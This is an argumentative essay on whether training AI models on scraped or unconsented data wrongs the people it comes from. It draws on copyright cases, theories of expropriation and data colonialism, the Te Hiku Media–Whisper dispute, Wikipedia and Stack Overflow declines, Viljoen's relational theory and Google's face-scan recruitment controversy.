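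A rule based on licensing markets would also be partly circular. Developers will pay for licences if they think the law requires them, and courts would then treat those payments as evidence that training without a licence does harm. The rule would also favour people with organised markets, such as publishers, who could show that they had lost licence fees. The bystander could not show this, because there is no market for messages about a friend's illness.

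European courts have disagreed about whether a trained model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because it did not store them. The same month, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorised. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams 2026) reports that, as of 5 November 2026, US courts had not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work. CCIA expects the next major opportunity to settle the question to come in a group of lawsuits against OpenAI.

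### When someone trains on a developer's model

AI developers sometimes object when others train on their models' outputs. In distillation, a company trains a model on a stronger model's answers, which is often much cheaper than starting from scratch. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models, and many writers and artists pointed out that OpenAI had trained on their work without asking.

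The accusation of hypocrisy has some merit. Developers often defend scraping by saying that anyone may learn from material they can lawfully access, that a model keeps patterns rather than copies, and that the creator still has her work. A company that trains on a chatbot's answers can make the same arguments, and it has also paid for access, unlike the developer that scraped the illustrator's portfolio.

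A developer could reply that its customers agreed to its terms, whereas the illustrator's website only displayed her pictures. This difference is important legally, but less so morally. The novelists who print a refusal of AI training in their books have made their wishes just as clear. Moreover, Perault argues that copyright law protects a right to learn, which websites should not be able to override by contract. If that principle is good for a newspaper's website, it is hard to see why a chatbot company's terms should be exempt.

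Developers have a better complaint when a rival opens thousands of accounts under false names or evades limits on use. That complaint, like Alsup's objection to the pirated books, is about how the rival got access, so it doesn't apply to a rival that gets the same answers honestly.

The developer's other argument is economic. Building a model is expensive, and a rival that can distil it cheaply may undercut the developer before it has recovered the cost. This complaint is reasonable, but the illustrator can make it too. The developer might reply that the rival depends heavily on one model, while no single artist made much difference to the original. But the lorry driver could also say that no single person who pushed made much difference, and would still have reason to thank them.

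This doesn't prove that training is theft, because a developer could become consistent by letting rivals distil its models instead of paying artists. To be consistent themselves, artists who say a developer steals an illustrator's labour by learning from her pictures must also say that a rival steals the labour of the developer's engineers by learning from its model without permission. On their view, the rival also takes some of the illustrator's labour again, since part of what its model learns came from her pictures.

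## Do dispossession, enclosure and colonialism describe what happens to data?

In both Locke's theory and copyright law, the question is whether somebody took a thing from its owner. Critics of capitalism have often asked how a whole class of things, such as common land or records of people's behaviour, came to be treated as free to take. Most of their answers start from Marx's account of how capitalism began.

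### Taking without an exchange

In *Capital* (1867), Marx argued that the first fortunes came from a violent process he called primitive accumulation, and not from the savings of hard-working people, as some earlier economists had claimed. From the late fifteenth century, English landlords fenced off commons where villagers had grazed animals and gathered wood, and evicted tenants to make room for sheep. In Scotland, between 1814 and 1820, the Duchess of Sutherland cleared about 15,000 people from land where their families had long lived. The landlords gained property, and the people they drove out had to work for wages because they could no longer feed themselves. Marx also counted slavery and the plunder of the colonies as primitive accumulation.

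AI training resembles only part of this, because the illustrator keeps her pens and her skill and can go on working for herself. If she loses her clients to an image generator and has to find a job, she ends up in a similar position to the villagers, but because of competition rather than eviction.

The geographer David Harvey argued in *The New Imperialism* (2003) that this kind of taking never stopped. His examples of "accumulation by dispossession" include the privatisation of public water, patents on genetic material, and the music industry's use of songs and styles from poor communities. The music example resembles what artists say about AI. But the historian Robert Brenner objected that Harvey had applied the term to too many different things. Selling a state water company and patenting a farmer's seed have little in common, except that both put something into private hands.

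Nancy Fraser's distinction between exploitation and expropriation is more precise. *Expropriation and Exploitation in Racialized Capitalism* (Fraser 2016) follows Marx in describing exploited workers as legally free people who sell their labour for a wage. In expropriation, someone confiscates people's labour, land or other assets without such a contract and uses them to make more capital. "Simple theft is not enough", she writes, so a pirate who buries his treasure has not expropriated anyone in her sense. The confiscation can also look like ordinary business, as when a lender forecloses on a predatory home loan.

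Marx used primitive accumulation to explain how capitalism started, whereas Fraser thinks companies need expropriation continually. Expropriation gives them materials for less than it costs to produce them, which is especially tempting when competition is intense.

Her distinction sorts the five cases fairly well. The chatbot user's case is closer to exploitation, because he accepted terms and gets a service in return, though not a wage. The illustrator's is closer to expropriation, because the developer gave her nothing and used her pictures to build a product it sells. The same is true of the speakers of the small language. The forum writer had a deal with her platform but none with the developer, so her case has elements of both. The bystander also got nothing, but her one message adds so little to the model that "expropriation" seems too strong a word.

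But Fraser's distinction is also about political status. States protect free workers from confiscation, at least in theory, and leave other people open to it "again and again". She means slaves, colonised peoples and others whom the law has treated as lesser, mostly along racial lines. The illustrator does not fit this part of the theory well, because she has copyright and can sue, as Sarah Andersen did. A language community whose government once tried to stamp out its language fits much better.

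Fraser gives the illustrator a name for her complaint, confiscation, which does not require an exchange. But calling something confiscation assumes that the person it was taken from had a claim to it, and the illustrator would still have to show that she had one.

### Zuboff, Cohen, and Couldry and Mejias on data

In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff says that companies take "behavioural surplus", meaning records of people's behaviour beyond what a company needs to run and improve its service. Google at first used its search records to improve search. After the dot-com crash of 2000, when investors wanted profits, it began using the leftover records to predict which advertisements people would click on.

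Zuboff describes four steps by which companies get away with this. A company enters an undefended part of life and takes data from it. People get used to this while lawsuits and inquiries drag on. If the pressure grows, the company makes limited changes, and then it redirects its efforts to keep the data coming. Her main example is Google's Street View, whose cars collected data from home wifi networks while photographing the streets. Meta's retreat over Muse Image, which left the company's training on public posts unchanged, is similar.

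However, AI developers don't want quite the same thing from people's data as the companies Zuboff describes. She objects to companies selling predictions of people's behaviour and using those predictions to steer what people do. A developer that trains on a plumber's advice wants information about boilers and has little use for the plumber's habits. Zuboff also accepts that a company may use people's data to improve the service it gives them, and a developer can say that it trains on chatbot users' conversations for this reason.

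Julie Cohen pays more attention to the law. In *The Biopolitical Public Domain* (2018), she argues that law and business practice have created something like a public domain for personal data. The public domain normally means works that anyone may use because no one has copyright in them. ("Biopolitical" comes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault and refers to the management of whole populations.) Companies treat data about people as a resource that belongs to whoever collects it. They also call it "raw", which makes their own processing look like the productive part and helps to justify legal protection for the results, for instance as trade secrets.

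Cohen was writing about personal data, but this fits AI training well. Many developers treat the forum writer's posts as free for anyone to learn from, yet keep the trained model secret and forbid customers to use its answers to build a competitor. A change of status like this is not always unjust. A novelist makes a book out of ideas that nobody owns, and most people think she should have copyright in it. But her readers are free to reuse the ideas in her book, while the developer's terms try to stop rivals from reusing what they learn from the model's answers.

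Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias make the largest claim, arguing in *The Costs of Connection* (2019) that companies are appropriating human life itself by turning it into data, which they call data colonialism. In their view, historical colonialism combined the seizure of resources, unequal relations that made the seizure possible, an unequal division of the profits, and ideas that made it all seem natural. They find all four in the data economy. Companies, they argue, arrange for more of everyday life to pass through platforms that record it, on terms that users cannot negotiate, and then describe the data as something that was simply there. Couldry and Mejias compare those terms to the *Requerimiento*, a declaration that Spanish conquerors read in Spanish to people who could not understand it, before taking their land.

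The philosopher Fabio Paglieri applies the idea of data colonialism to generative AI. He argues that models need data as car engines need petrol, and that since drivers pay for petrol, the people who supply the data should get a share of what AI earns. He doesn't expect copyright to help, because he thinks the problem is how companies divide the benefits, not who owns which work. He means the colonial comparison to be historically accurate. In his account, companies have moved into parts of private life that nobody defended because nobody thought they were worth money, and they profit because people don't understand well what their data is worth.

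The petrol comparison does not prove as much as Paglieri wants. A wine grower needs sunshine but owes nobody for it. Unlike sunshine, data comes from people, but so do the English language and the rules of arithmetic, which developers also use for free. Paglieri's better argument does not depend on money. Someone might be happy for strangers to see her holiday photographs and still object to a company using them to train a model that makes pornography. He concludes that the public should decide together what companies may train on. Payment alone would not meet her objection, and neither would a setting on each person's account, because a model trained on other women's photographs could make the same pictures.

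### Does training enclose the commons?

Enclosure means turning something people used in common into private property. Wikipedia is a commons in roughly this sense. Volunteers write it, anyone can read it, and its licence lets people reuse the articles, even for profit, if they credit the authors and share adaptations on the same terms. But when a landlord fenced off a field for sheep, villagers could no longer graze their cows there. Wikipedia's articles are non-rival, so people can still read them however many models have trained on them.

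So copying the articles does not enclose them. But Wikipedia also depends on servers, editors' time, and visitors who may become editors or donors, and these are rival. In *Wait, not like that*, the American technology writer Molly White thinks the danger is to these resources. She sees no harm in a chatbot using Wikipedia to teach a child that carbon dioxide traps heat. In her view, the harm comes when developers burden the site's servers with automated requests and give answers without credit, so that readers never learn where the information came from or that they could help maintain it.

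There is some evidence for both worries. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth used to download its images and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of bots. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic, because they request obscure pages that the foundation does not cache locally. In October 2025 it reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year, which it blamed partly on search engines and chatbots that answer people's questions directly.

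Contributions have fallen more sharply on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Relative to those sites, activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. Experienced users cut back about as much as beginners, and the quality of posts, as measured by other users' votes, did not change significantly. This suggests the site was losing good posts as well as repetitive questions.

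The comparison makes it fairly clear that ChatGPT caused much of the fall. That doesn't show that training without consent caused it, since a chatbot trained entirely on licensed text would probably have drawn away the same people. Those people also got help faster than they would have from a forum, but everyone who would later have found the public answer is worse off.

Many websites have responded by restricting crawlers, the programs that scrape pages. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, audited about 14,000 web domains that supply common training datasets. Within one year, new restrictions in robots.txt files covered at least 5% of the text in one widely used dataset, and at least 28% of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. These restrictions often affect academic researchers and web archives as well as AI companies. White warns that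 paywalls and registration pages do similar damage by keeping out many of the people the work was meant for.

In the enclosure analogy, platforms resemble the English landlords more than AI developers do. In 2024 Reddit began to block crawlers whose operators had no agreement with it, and for a time Google was the only major search engine that showed new Reddit posts. In August 2025 Reddit said it would stop the Internet Archive, a non-profit library, from saving most Reddit pages, because AI companies had been scraping the saved copies. The enclosure is only partial, since people can still read the site, but Reddit now charges for a kind of access that used to be free, and its users wrote the material.

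Users have little power to withdraw their work. When Stack Overflow announced a deal with OpenAI in May 2024, some users deleted or defaced their own answers in protest. The company restored the answers and suspended some of those users. It could point out that they had permanently licensed their answers to the public, and that other programmers relied on them. The plumbing forum could tell the forum writer the same thing, and it would be a good reason to keep her answers online, but not much of a reason to charge AI developers for them and keep all the money.

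### Te Hiku Media and Whisper

The language community has a close counterpart in New Zealand, which once forbade Māori children to speak their language at school. Five Māori tribes own Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in the far north. It has been on the air since 1990 and has built up an archive of recordings of fluent speakers, many of them elders. Transcribing the recordings by hand was very slow. According to Te Hiku Media's *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), the broadcaster won funding in 2018 to teach computers Māori, then built a transcription tool and a synthetic Māori voice.

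To train the software, Te Hiku needed many people to read sentences aloud. Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2022 that about 2,500 volunteers recorded some 310 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku could ask for this because Māori communities trusted it. It describes itself as the guardian of the recordings, not their owner, and its licence requires that any benefit go back to the people the data came from. It will not release the data openly because it thinks most Māori lack the resources to use open data and outside companies would gain instead.

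In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model that can transcribe Māori. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) report in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* that OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio found online with transcripts. Software sorted the recordings by language. The paper does not list the websites the audio came from.

Te Hiku replied with a widely read essay by Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023), *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*. They counted 1,381 hours of Māori and 338 hours of Hawaiian in the training data, according to extracts in the Open University's *Cultural Case Study*. The real amount of Māori may be lower, because OpenAI's paper acknowledges that most of its supposed Welsh translation data was English speech that the software had mislabelled, and the same could have happened with Māori.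 The essay's main questions do not depend on the number of hours. Those quoted in Willison (2023), which has the same title, include where OpenAI got the data, "who gave them access to it", and who gave OpenAI the right to make something from it and release the result.

Te Hiku holds that only Māori should sell services in the Māori language, particularly since other people once tried to make it extinct. Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*, reports a similar argument by the Māori technologist Amber Craig. Colonial officials surveyed and mapped Māori land before taking it, and the profits went overseas. Craig expects technology companies to do the same with Māori knowledge and then sell it back to Māori. She and others at Papawai Marae, a Māori meeting place, are considering how to bring back data about their land and water and store it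 there.

OpenAI could answer that it gave Whisper away for anyone to download, and Te Hiku's own staff were at first excited about adapting it into a bilingual model. Leaving Māori out would also have done some harm. 1619 Education points out that when everyday software works only in the most common languages, people have to use those languages instead of their own. Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages* reports that Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, also accepts that generative AI can help to revive Indigenous languages.

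Jones's complaint is about who is in charge. Scoop (2024) quotes him as saying that OpenAI and Google would not release tools with such bad Māori pronunciation if fluent speakers had been involved in making them. Many learners of Māori are children, so an error in a popular app could spread. In *Māori language governance & removal*, mmitchell proposed that OpenAI retrain Whisper without Māori. Even if OpenAI agreed, it could not take back the copies people have already downloaded.

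### Who decides for a language?

If the wrong is that nobody asked for consent, someone must have the right to give or refuse it. Privacy and copyright laws mostly give rights to individuals. *From co-generated data to generative AI* (Massey, Simperl and colleagues, 2024), whose case studies include the speech recognition model Whisper, found that the rights of communities rarely apply to data that many people produce together. Tahu Kukutai (2024) notes that many people now recognise the limits of individual data rights, since companies can draw conclusions about whole groups, but that collective rights have hardly entered the public debate.

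Indigenous researchers have tried to fill this gap. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles, which stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They were a response to the FAIR principles, which scientists use to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Under CARE, the people the data concerns should also benefit from it and have authority over how others use it. The Māori data sovereignty principles of 2018 are more specific. They give Māori the right to decide which data is open and which is restricted, and they put collective rights above individual rights in some cases.

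Collective authority would stop a willing minority of speakers from deciding for the rest, which individual consent could not do. But someone has to speak for the group. Te Hiku answers to five tribes, and other Māori may want different things. *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led sovereign AI* (Te Ao Māori News, 2026) describes another Māori-led project, whose researchers want tools that speak the different dialects because a single standard form loses much of the language's richness. A speaker who wants to give her own recordings to OpenAI may also resent a committee's power to stop her.

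Every government has some version of these difficulties, and nobody concludes that a country has no say over its fisheries. They count against giving one organisation a permanent veto over all material in Māori, but much less against asking an organisation like Te Hiku before using recordings it collected.

### Cultural appropriation

OpenAI's use of Māori could also be wrong as cultural appropriation, in which members of one culture take or use what belongs to another. In *AI Music Scraping Sparks Fears for Indigenous Cultural Rights*, Husband (2026) reports that Indigenous artists and intellectual property experts are concerned about AI's use of Māori, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander music.

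The philosopher James O. Young is sceptical of most such complaints. In *Cultural Appropriation and the Arts* (2008), he distinguished taking objects, such as a carving from a temple, from using content, such as a style or a story. Taking the carving is often theft, but he denied that a culture owns its styles and general ideas, and thought that using them is usually harmless. He made an exception for uses that cause profound offence, though even these can be permissible if they have enough artistic or social value. On his view, a model that transcribes everyday Māori would probably be acceptable, but one that recites sacred genealogies in a dead elder's voice might not be.

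Erich Hatala Matthes puts more weight on power. In *Cultural Appropriation Without Cultural Essentialism?* (2016) he argued that appropriation can harm people who are already oppressed, for example when the public believes outsiders' accounts of a culture over its members' own. A speech model could cause this harm if learners came to trust its pronunciation over their grandparents'. Matthes also warned that trying to prevent such harm with rules about who counts as a real member can hurt people at the edges of a group, such as those who grew up far from their tribe. This matters for Te Hiku because 84% of the members of its five tribes live outside the far north.

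In *Cultural Appropriation and the Intimacy of Groups* (2019), C. Thi Nguyen and Matthew Strohl offer an explanation that doesn't depend on ownership or harm. They compare some cultural practices to a couple's private habits. If a couple asks a colleague not to use their pet names for each other and he does so anyway, he does something wrong, even though he has stolen nothing. Groups can have intimate practices too, and a group's request that outsiders avoid those practices deserves respect without further proof.

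This works well for recordings that grandparents made for their grandchildren, but less well for the language as a whole. New Zealand's government wants a million people to speak basic Māori by 2040, and a language that schools teach to everyone is not an intimate practice in the same way. The speakers in the fifth case therefore have a stronger objection to the use of their own recordings than to an outsider's model of the language built from textbooks and public broadcasts.

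### Objections to the colonial comparison

Couldry and Mejias compare the function of data collection with that of colonialism: both appropriate resources on a huge scale and prepare the way for a new form of capitalism. They accept that data companies do not use the violence of colonisers, who killed and enslaved people, took their children and drove them from their homes. But that violence was a large part of what made colonialism wrong, so a similar function alone does not make data collection as wrong as colonialism was.

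The comparison can also hide differences between contributors. In *Decolonization Is Not a Metaphor* (2012), Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang objected to using the language of decolonisation for every kind of injustice, because it lets people forget that Indigenous peoples want their land back. If data colonialism happens to everyone who uses the internet, then a Māori elder and the descendant of the settler who took her family's farm are its victims in the same way. Te Hiku and Craig avoid this mistake because they are talking about a particular people, whose land was taken and whose language was suppressed, and who can see a connection between that history and what companies are doing now.

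Zuboff's theory has a different weakness. The technology critic Evgeny Morozov argued in *Capitalism's New Clothes* (2019) that she mistakes ordinary capitalism for something new. He says her argument is circular because it explains companies' surveillance by the demands of surveillance capitalism. A simpler explanation is that companies pursue profit in whatever way works, and collecting behavioural data worked for Google.

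Events since then mostly support Morozov. As generative AI became profitable, companies that had collected clicks turned to books, drawings and computer code, and later to licensed archives and office emails. A critic who focuses on surveillance would have little to say about a developer that bought all its data openly and used it to dominate the market. Zuboff's defenders can reply that a new method may need new rules even if the motive is old. Factory owners wanted profit just as merchants had, but factories needed safety laws that markets had not.

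All these theories describe a pattern without proving a wrong, which is their hardest problem. Harvey and Cohen show how something that nobody sold became a source of private profit. The same is true of the first printed collections of folk tales, and of a plumber who charges for what he learned on a forum. The enclosure of the English commons was wrong because villagers had rights to the land and needed it to live. Anyone who calls AI training enclosure or expropriation has to show that contributors had and lost something comparable.

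The Māori speakers can do this. Colonial governments took from them, among other things, a say over their own language, and a company that ignores them makes it harder to regain. The illustrator has no such history with the developer. She can say that companies have grown rich from artists' work while artists have become poorer, but then her case depends on whether that outcome is unjust, whatever she calls the process that led to it.

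## Is the real complaint about who gains and who loses?

Many people who object to AI training might object less if everyone shared the profits. Their complaint would then be about fairness, which has three meanings in arguments about AI. A model is fair if it works equally well for different groups of people, for instance if a speech recogniser makes no more mistakes in Māori than in English. A bargain is fair if neither side takes advantage of the other, and many theories of exploitation are accounts of what that requires. A distribution is fair if everyone in a society has a just share of its wealth, opportunities and power, whether or not they have dealt with one another.

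A developer can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, it could pay speakers of a small language generously for their recordings and build a model that works very well in their language, while most of the profits go to shareholders who were already rich.

### What exploitation adds to unjust distribution

If the complaint is about distribution, it doesn't matter whose work the developer copied. Two illustrators who each lost half their income to the same image generator could complain equally, even if the developer trained on one's online portfolio and the other had only ever shown her drawings to clients in person. A rich novelist whose books the developer copied would have little to complain about, and less than a cashier who lost his job to a self-service till.

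Downes (2025), a Canadian writer on online learning, raises a similar problem for proposals to spend tax money on creators, public broadcasters and a few other groups. He asks what would be left for the people who sweep the floors where the creators work. His question is hard to answer if the aim is a fairer distribution, since many cleaners earn less than many illustrators. To justify funding the illustrators and not the cleaners, one has to point to something only the illustrators did, such as supplying the data.

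Exploitation and free riding can provide that answer because they connect a particular person's loss or contribution to a particular company's gain. They explain why the developer should pay the first illustrator, whereas a government could correct an unjust distribution through ordinary taxes without asking where anyone's money came from. But it is hard to show that a developer exploits someone it has never dealt with, and a complaint about distribution does not require this. So the distributive complaint is easier to establish, though it has less to do with data.

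### Who has lost income so far

The best evidence of losses comes from freelance work. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) compared freelancers on the website Upwork in occupations more and less exposed to AI. After ChatGPT's release, those in exposed occupations such as writing got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. After the release of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, earnings in exposed visual occupations fell by about 9%. A good track record did not seem to protect freelancers. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu) found that image generators reduced job advertisements for image creation on a freelance platform by 17%.

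The Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed about 800 of its members in January 2024. It found that 26% of illustrators and 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI. Members who had lost work had more reason to reply, so the true shares may have been lower.

Salaried workers seem to have done better. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers to official pay records and found no significant effect on earnings or hours in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including journalism and marketing. One likely reason is that employers rarely cut salaries within a year or two, whereas many illustrators live on commissions, and a client can decide not to place the next one.

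These studies cover the tools of 2022 to 2024, which were much weaker than those available in late 2026, so losses may now be larger. None of them separates the effect of training without consent from the effect of having a good image generator at all. But they support the claim that some freelancers have lost heavily, while developers and a great many clients and users have gained.

### Free data and inequality

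In *Big Data Justice*, Spiekermann, Slavny and colleagues (2021) object to the view that public data should be free for anyone to use. They argue that free use promotes unwanted inequality, because AI companies train on public data without paying and keep the profits. They are responding to defenders of free use, who argue that data is plentiful and that using it does not make it worse.

The inequality arises even though everyone has the same permission. Anyone can read the plumbing forum, but very few organisations can afford the computers and engineers needed to turn billions of such pages into a model. A rule that lets everybody use the data freely therefore benefits those organisations far more than the forum writer.

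Charging for data might hurt small developers most and so make the largest companies even more dominant. Spiekermann and colleagues propose a progressive tax on data use, which could avoid this by charging the heaviest users higher rates. They say only that charging for extensive use is "pro tanto" permissible and desirable, meaning there is a good reason for it that other reasons might outweigh.

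Their other objection is that contributors did not and could not anticipate that anyone would use their information to train AI. This objection does not depend on inequality, since the forum writer could raise it against a charity as well as a company. It is also weak on its own. People who wrote letters in 1850 could not have anticipated a historian's searchable database, and few of us think the historian wrongs them. But the objection does help to rebut the common defence that the forum writer accepted free use of her posts for training when she published them. A developer cannot easily argue this if nobody at the time could have known what training was.

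### Viljoen on data and groups

The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen thinks that sharing the money more equally would leave the main problem in place. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), she describes data as creating a vertical relation between a person and the company that collects her data, and horizontal relations between that person and everyone who resembles her in some way the company can use.

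In her example, a former gang member called Adam posts photographs of his tattoos on a website for enthusiasts. He labels them as gang tattoos to help identify other members. A company trains tattoo-recognition software on the photographs, and the police use it to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. Adam shared the pictures willingly and approves of the result. Asking for his consent more carefully, or paying him more, would not help Ben.

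LPE Project's *Data Governance for a Society of Equals* gives the everyday example of a woman who lets Google collect her data, "even for a wage". Companies can use that data on other women, other cat lovers and other people who let their phone batteries run down.

Viljoen does not regard these effects on other people as accidental. A factory would eliminate its pollution if that cost nothing, but a company would want to keep what Adam's data reveals about people like Ben, because that is a large part of what makes the data valuable. She adds that a market in data can make matters worse. For example, US immigration officers bought location data from a broker called Venntel, when they might have needed a warrant to get it from phone companies or app makers.

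On her view, collecting and using data is wrong when it creates or deepens unequal relations between groups, for instance by helping some people dominate others. It would still be wrong even if everyone got an equal share of the profits. *Data justice* is a wider body of work that treats the way data systems sort people as a matter of justice as well as individual privacy.

Viljoen was writing mainly about software that classifies people and predicts what they will do. A language model that has learned to explain boilers does neither. But horizontal relations still explain something about the illustrator's case that consent does not. An illustrator who lets a developer train on her work for a fee is in Adam's position, while one who refuses but still loses her clients is in Ben's.

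The comparison is limited because the police treat Ben as a suspect, while the illustrator faces competition. A plumber who agrees to train ten apprentices also creates competition for other plumbers, but we do not usually say he has wronged them. To apply Viljoen's theory to illustrators, we therefore need a reason to think that what happens to them is a form of domination, and lower earnings alone may not be enough.

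### The same scraping by a public body and by a firm

Comparing two imaginary projects can show how much of the complaint is about distribution. Both scrape the same websites, collect the same chat logs and train the same model, without asking anyone. A public body runs the first, offers the model to everyone for free and divides any profit equally among the whole population. A firm runs the second, charges for the model and keeps the profit.

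Some contributors would see a large difference between public and corporate use of their work. *Mining the commons* objects that Wikipedia's volunteers cannot say "yes for public good, no for corporate use". *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public trust that would scrape the internet and license the data to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. It argues that AI development lets a few capture what humanity produced together, and that justice requires redistribution.

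If the public body did the scraping, the forum writer would have little left to complain about. She wanted people with leaking taps to get help, and they would get it for free. The illustrator would no longer see a company grow rich from her pictures, but she would lose the same commissions. An equal share of the profit would probably replace only a small part of the income from them.

For the others, a public body could be as bad as a firm or worse. The bystander's message about her illness would be in the training data either way. The chatbot user might prefer that a company have the account of his marriage, since a company cannot prosecute him or stop his benefits. Speakers of the small language might find scraping by a public body harder to accept than scraping by a foreign firm if the body belonged to a state that once punished children for speaking the language. Dividing the profit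 among the whole population would also give the speakers very little.

Distribution therefore explains most of the forum writer's complaint and part of the illustrator's, but much less of the other three.

However, the two projects differ in who makes the decisions as well as who gets the money, as do the two in Viljoen's own comparison. A company she calls Watercorp records every time someone in a household fills a kettle or brushes their teeth, and might sell what it learns to insurers or use it to raise prices at busy times. A public authority, Waterorg, records the same things to share out water fairly in a drought. She thinks Waterorg's collection can be legitimate even if it is compulsory, provided its institutions represent everyone whose interests are at stake. Watercorp's collection is wrong because households have no say in what the data is for.

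Separating money from control gives four versions of the scraping project:

| Who runs it | Who gets the gains | Does it make wealth more unequal? | Can the public influence it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public body | Everyone | No | Yes, through politics |
| A public body | A few favoured companies | Yes | Yes, at least formally |
| A firm | Everyone | No | Only if the firm allows it |
| A firm | Its owners | Yes | Only if the firm allows it |

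The inequality objection in *Big Data Justice* does not apply to the generous firm in the third row, at least as far as money goes, but Viljoen would still object to it. She seems right in the case of the small language. If one billionaire owned the only good speech model and gave away every dollar it made, the speakers would still depend on his goodwill to use their language on a phone. Bot Populi's *Who Pays for the Commons* similarly argues that a charge on AI companies "solves only half the problem" if a few of them keep the capacity to run AI on a large scale.

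But public control may give people little say in practice. One vote every few years gives the forum writer almost no influence over a training dataset, and a national majority can outvote a few thousand speakers of another language. Viljoen accepts that democratic institutions must sometimes give minority interests special weight. *Towards a political theory of data justice* (Kwok and Chan, 2021) also starts from the public good and offers principles for restricting as well as guiding the state's use of data. A public body would need such limits even if it shared all its gains.

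### The conflict over inclusion

Making a model fair to its users can also lead a developer to treat contributors unfairly. Models tend to work worst for people who rarely appear in the training data. Nautilus' *The Bias in the Machine* reports that facial recognition matched African-American faces less accurately than white ones, partly because the datasets contained too few non-white faces. A developer who wants to correct this needs more pictures of non-white people.

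In 2019 Google said the face-unlocking feature it was preparing for its Pixel 4 phone should protect "as wide a range of people as possible", according to Android Authority. The *New York Daily News* then reported that contractors working for Google through the recruitment firm Randstad had offered people $5 gift cards for face scans. Route Fifty's *How an Attempt at Correcting Bias in Tech Goes Wrong* (2019) describes the allegations. Google had told the contractors to prioritize people with dark skin and encouraged them to approach homeless people. Managers had suggested describing the scan as a "selfie game", and some students did not remember hearing Google's name. In Los Angeles, contractors were supposed to tell homeless people that California law let them exchange the card for cash.

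A former contractor said homeless people were chosen because "they're the least likely to say anything to the media" (Wong, 2019, *Randstad allegedly instructs workers to target people of color*). Google suspended the project and said the alleged conduct broke its rules on truthfulness and consent.

Mozilla's *Companies obtain AI training data by violating privacy or manipulation* treats the case as disrespect for privacy. The people scanned also had good reason to complain that they were deceived. But neither complaint explains everything that seems wrong. Even if the contractors had explained the scan honestly, they would still have approached people for being poor and unlikely to make trouble, which is very close to what Allen Wood meant by exploitation. Unlike the illustrator, these contributors had a deal and were paid, but most people would probably still think the company treated them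 worse.

A higher price would have helped. Route Fifty's article objects that people who negotiate a high price for their data are "still for sale". That objection seems too strong, since professional models sell pictures of their faces and few of us think it degrades them. If Google's contractors had told people the truth, paid a decent fee and recruited openly among Black people of all incomes, most of the complaint would have disappeared.

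Companies can therefore often include more people without exploiting them, but doing so may take more time and money. Te Hiku Media found its volunteers because Māori communities already trusted it, and an outside company would first have to earn that trust. Scraping is usually quicker. Kahn (2019) reports in *Why Did Google Offer Black People $5 to Harvest Their Faces?* that IBM assembled a more diverse set of a million faces in the same year by taking pictures from Flickr and other public websites without asking the people in them.

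Some people also doubt that the group gains from being included. Stanford CIS's *Google reportedly targeted people with 'dark skin' to improve facial recognition* quotes Malkia Devich Cyril, founder of the racial justice organisation MediaJustice, as saying that nobody should aim to make facial recognition "easier to use against people of color". The same scans could improve both phones and police cameras, and someone who benefits when her phone recognises her may not benefit when a police camera does. In Viljoen's terms, the person who accepts the gift card is Adam, and anyone the camera later picks out is Ben.

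### Is there a duty to contribute data?

Some people would defend training without consent by pointing to its benefits. OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If each contributor loses very little and much of humanity gains, perhaps contributors ought to accept it.

Medical ethicists have made a similar argument about research. John Harris, in *Scientific research is a moral duty* (2005), argued that people who benefit from others' past participation in medical research are free riding if they refuse to take part when the risk and inconvenience are small. Ballantyne and Schaefer (2018), in *Consent and the ethical duty to participate in health data research*, concluded that this kind of duty justifies some studies of identifiable health records without the patients' explicit consent. They would have ethics committees examine the public benefit, public involvement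 and openness of those studies.

Viljoen adds that refusing to share data can hurt other people. If too few households let Waterorg record their water use, its drought plan will be worse for everyone, especially the poorest and driest districts. Similarly, a person who uses a chatbot every day but won't let anyone train on her words relies on other people's data.

This is a serious argument, and it probably justifies some training without individual consent, such as using old public web pages that contain nothing sensitive. But it does not cover all five cases. A duty to make small contributions does not require the illustrator to give up her livelihood, or the bystander to risk exposing her illness. The chatbot user could instead meet this duty by paying for his subscription.

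It also matters who collects the data. Citizens have a duty to pay taxes, but a company cannot collect them and keep the money. Drug companies profit from medical research, so profit alone cannot cancel a duty to contribute. But they need approval before they test a drug on people, and others can make the drug when its patents expire. AI developers generally decide for themselves what to train on, and some keep their models secret indefinitely.

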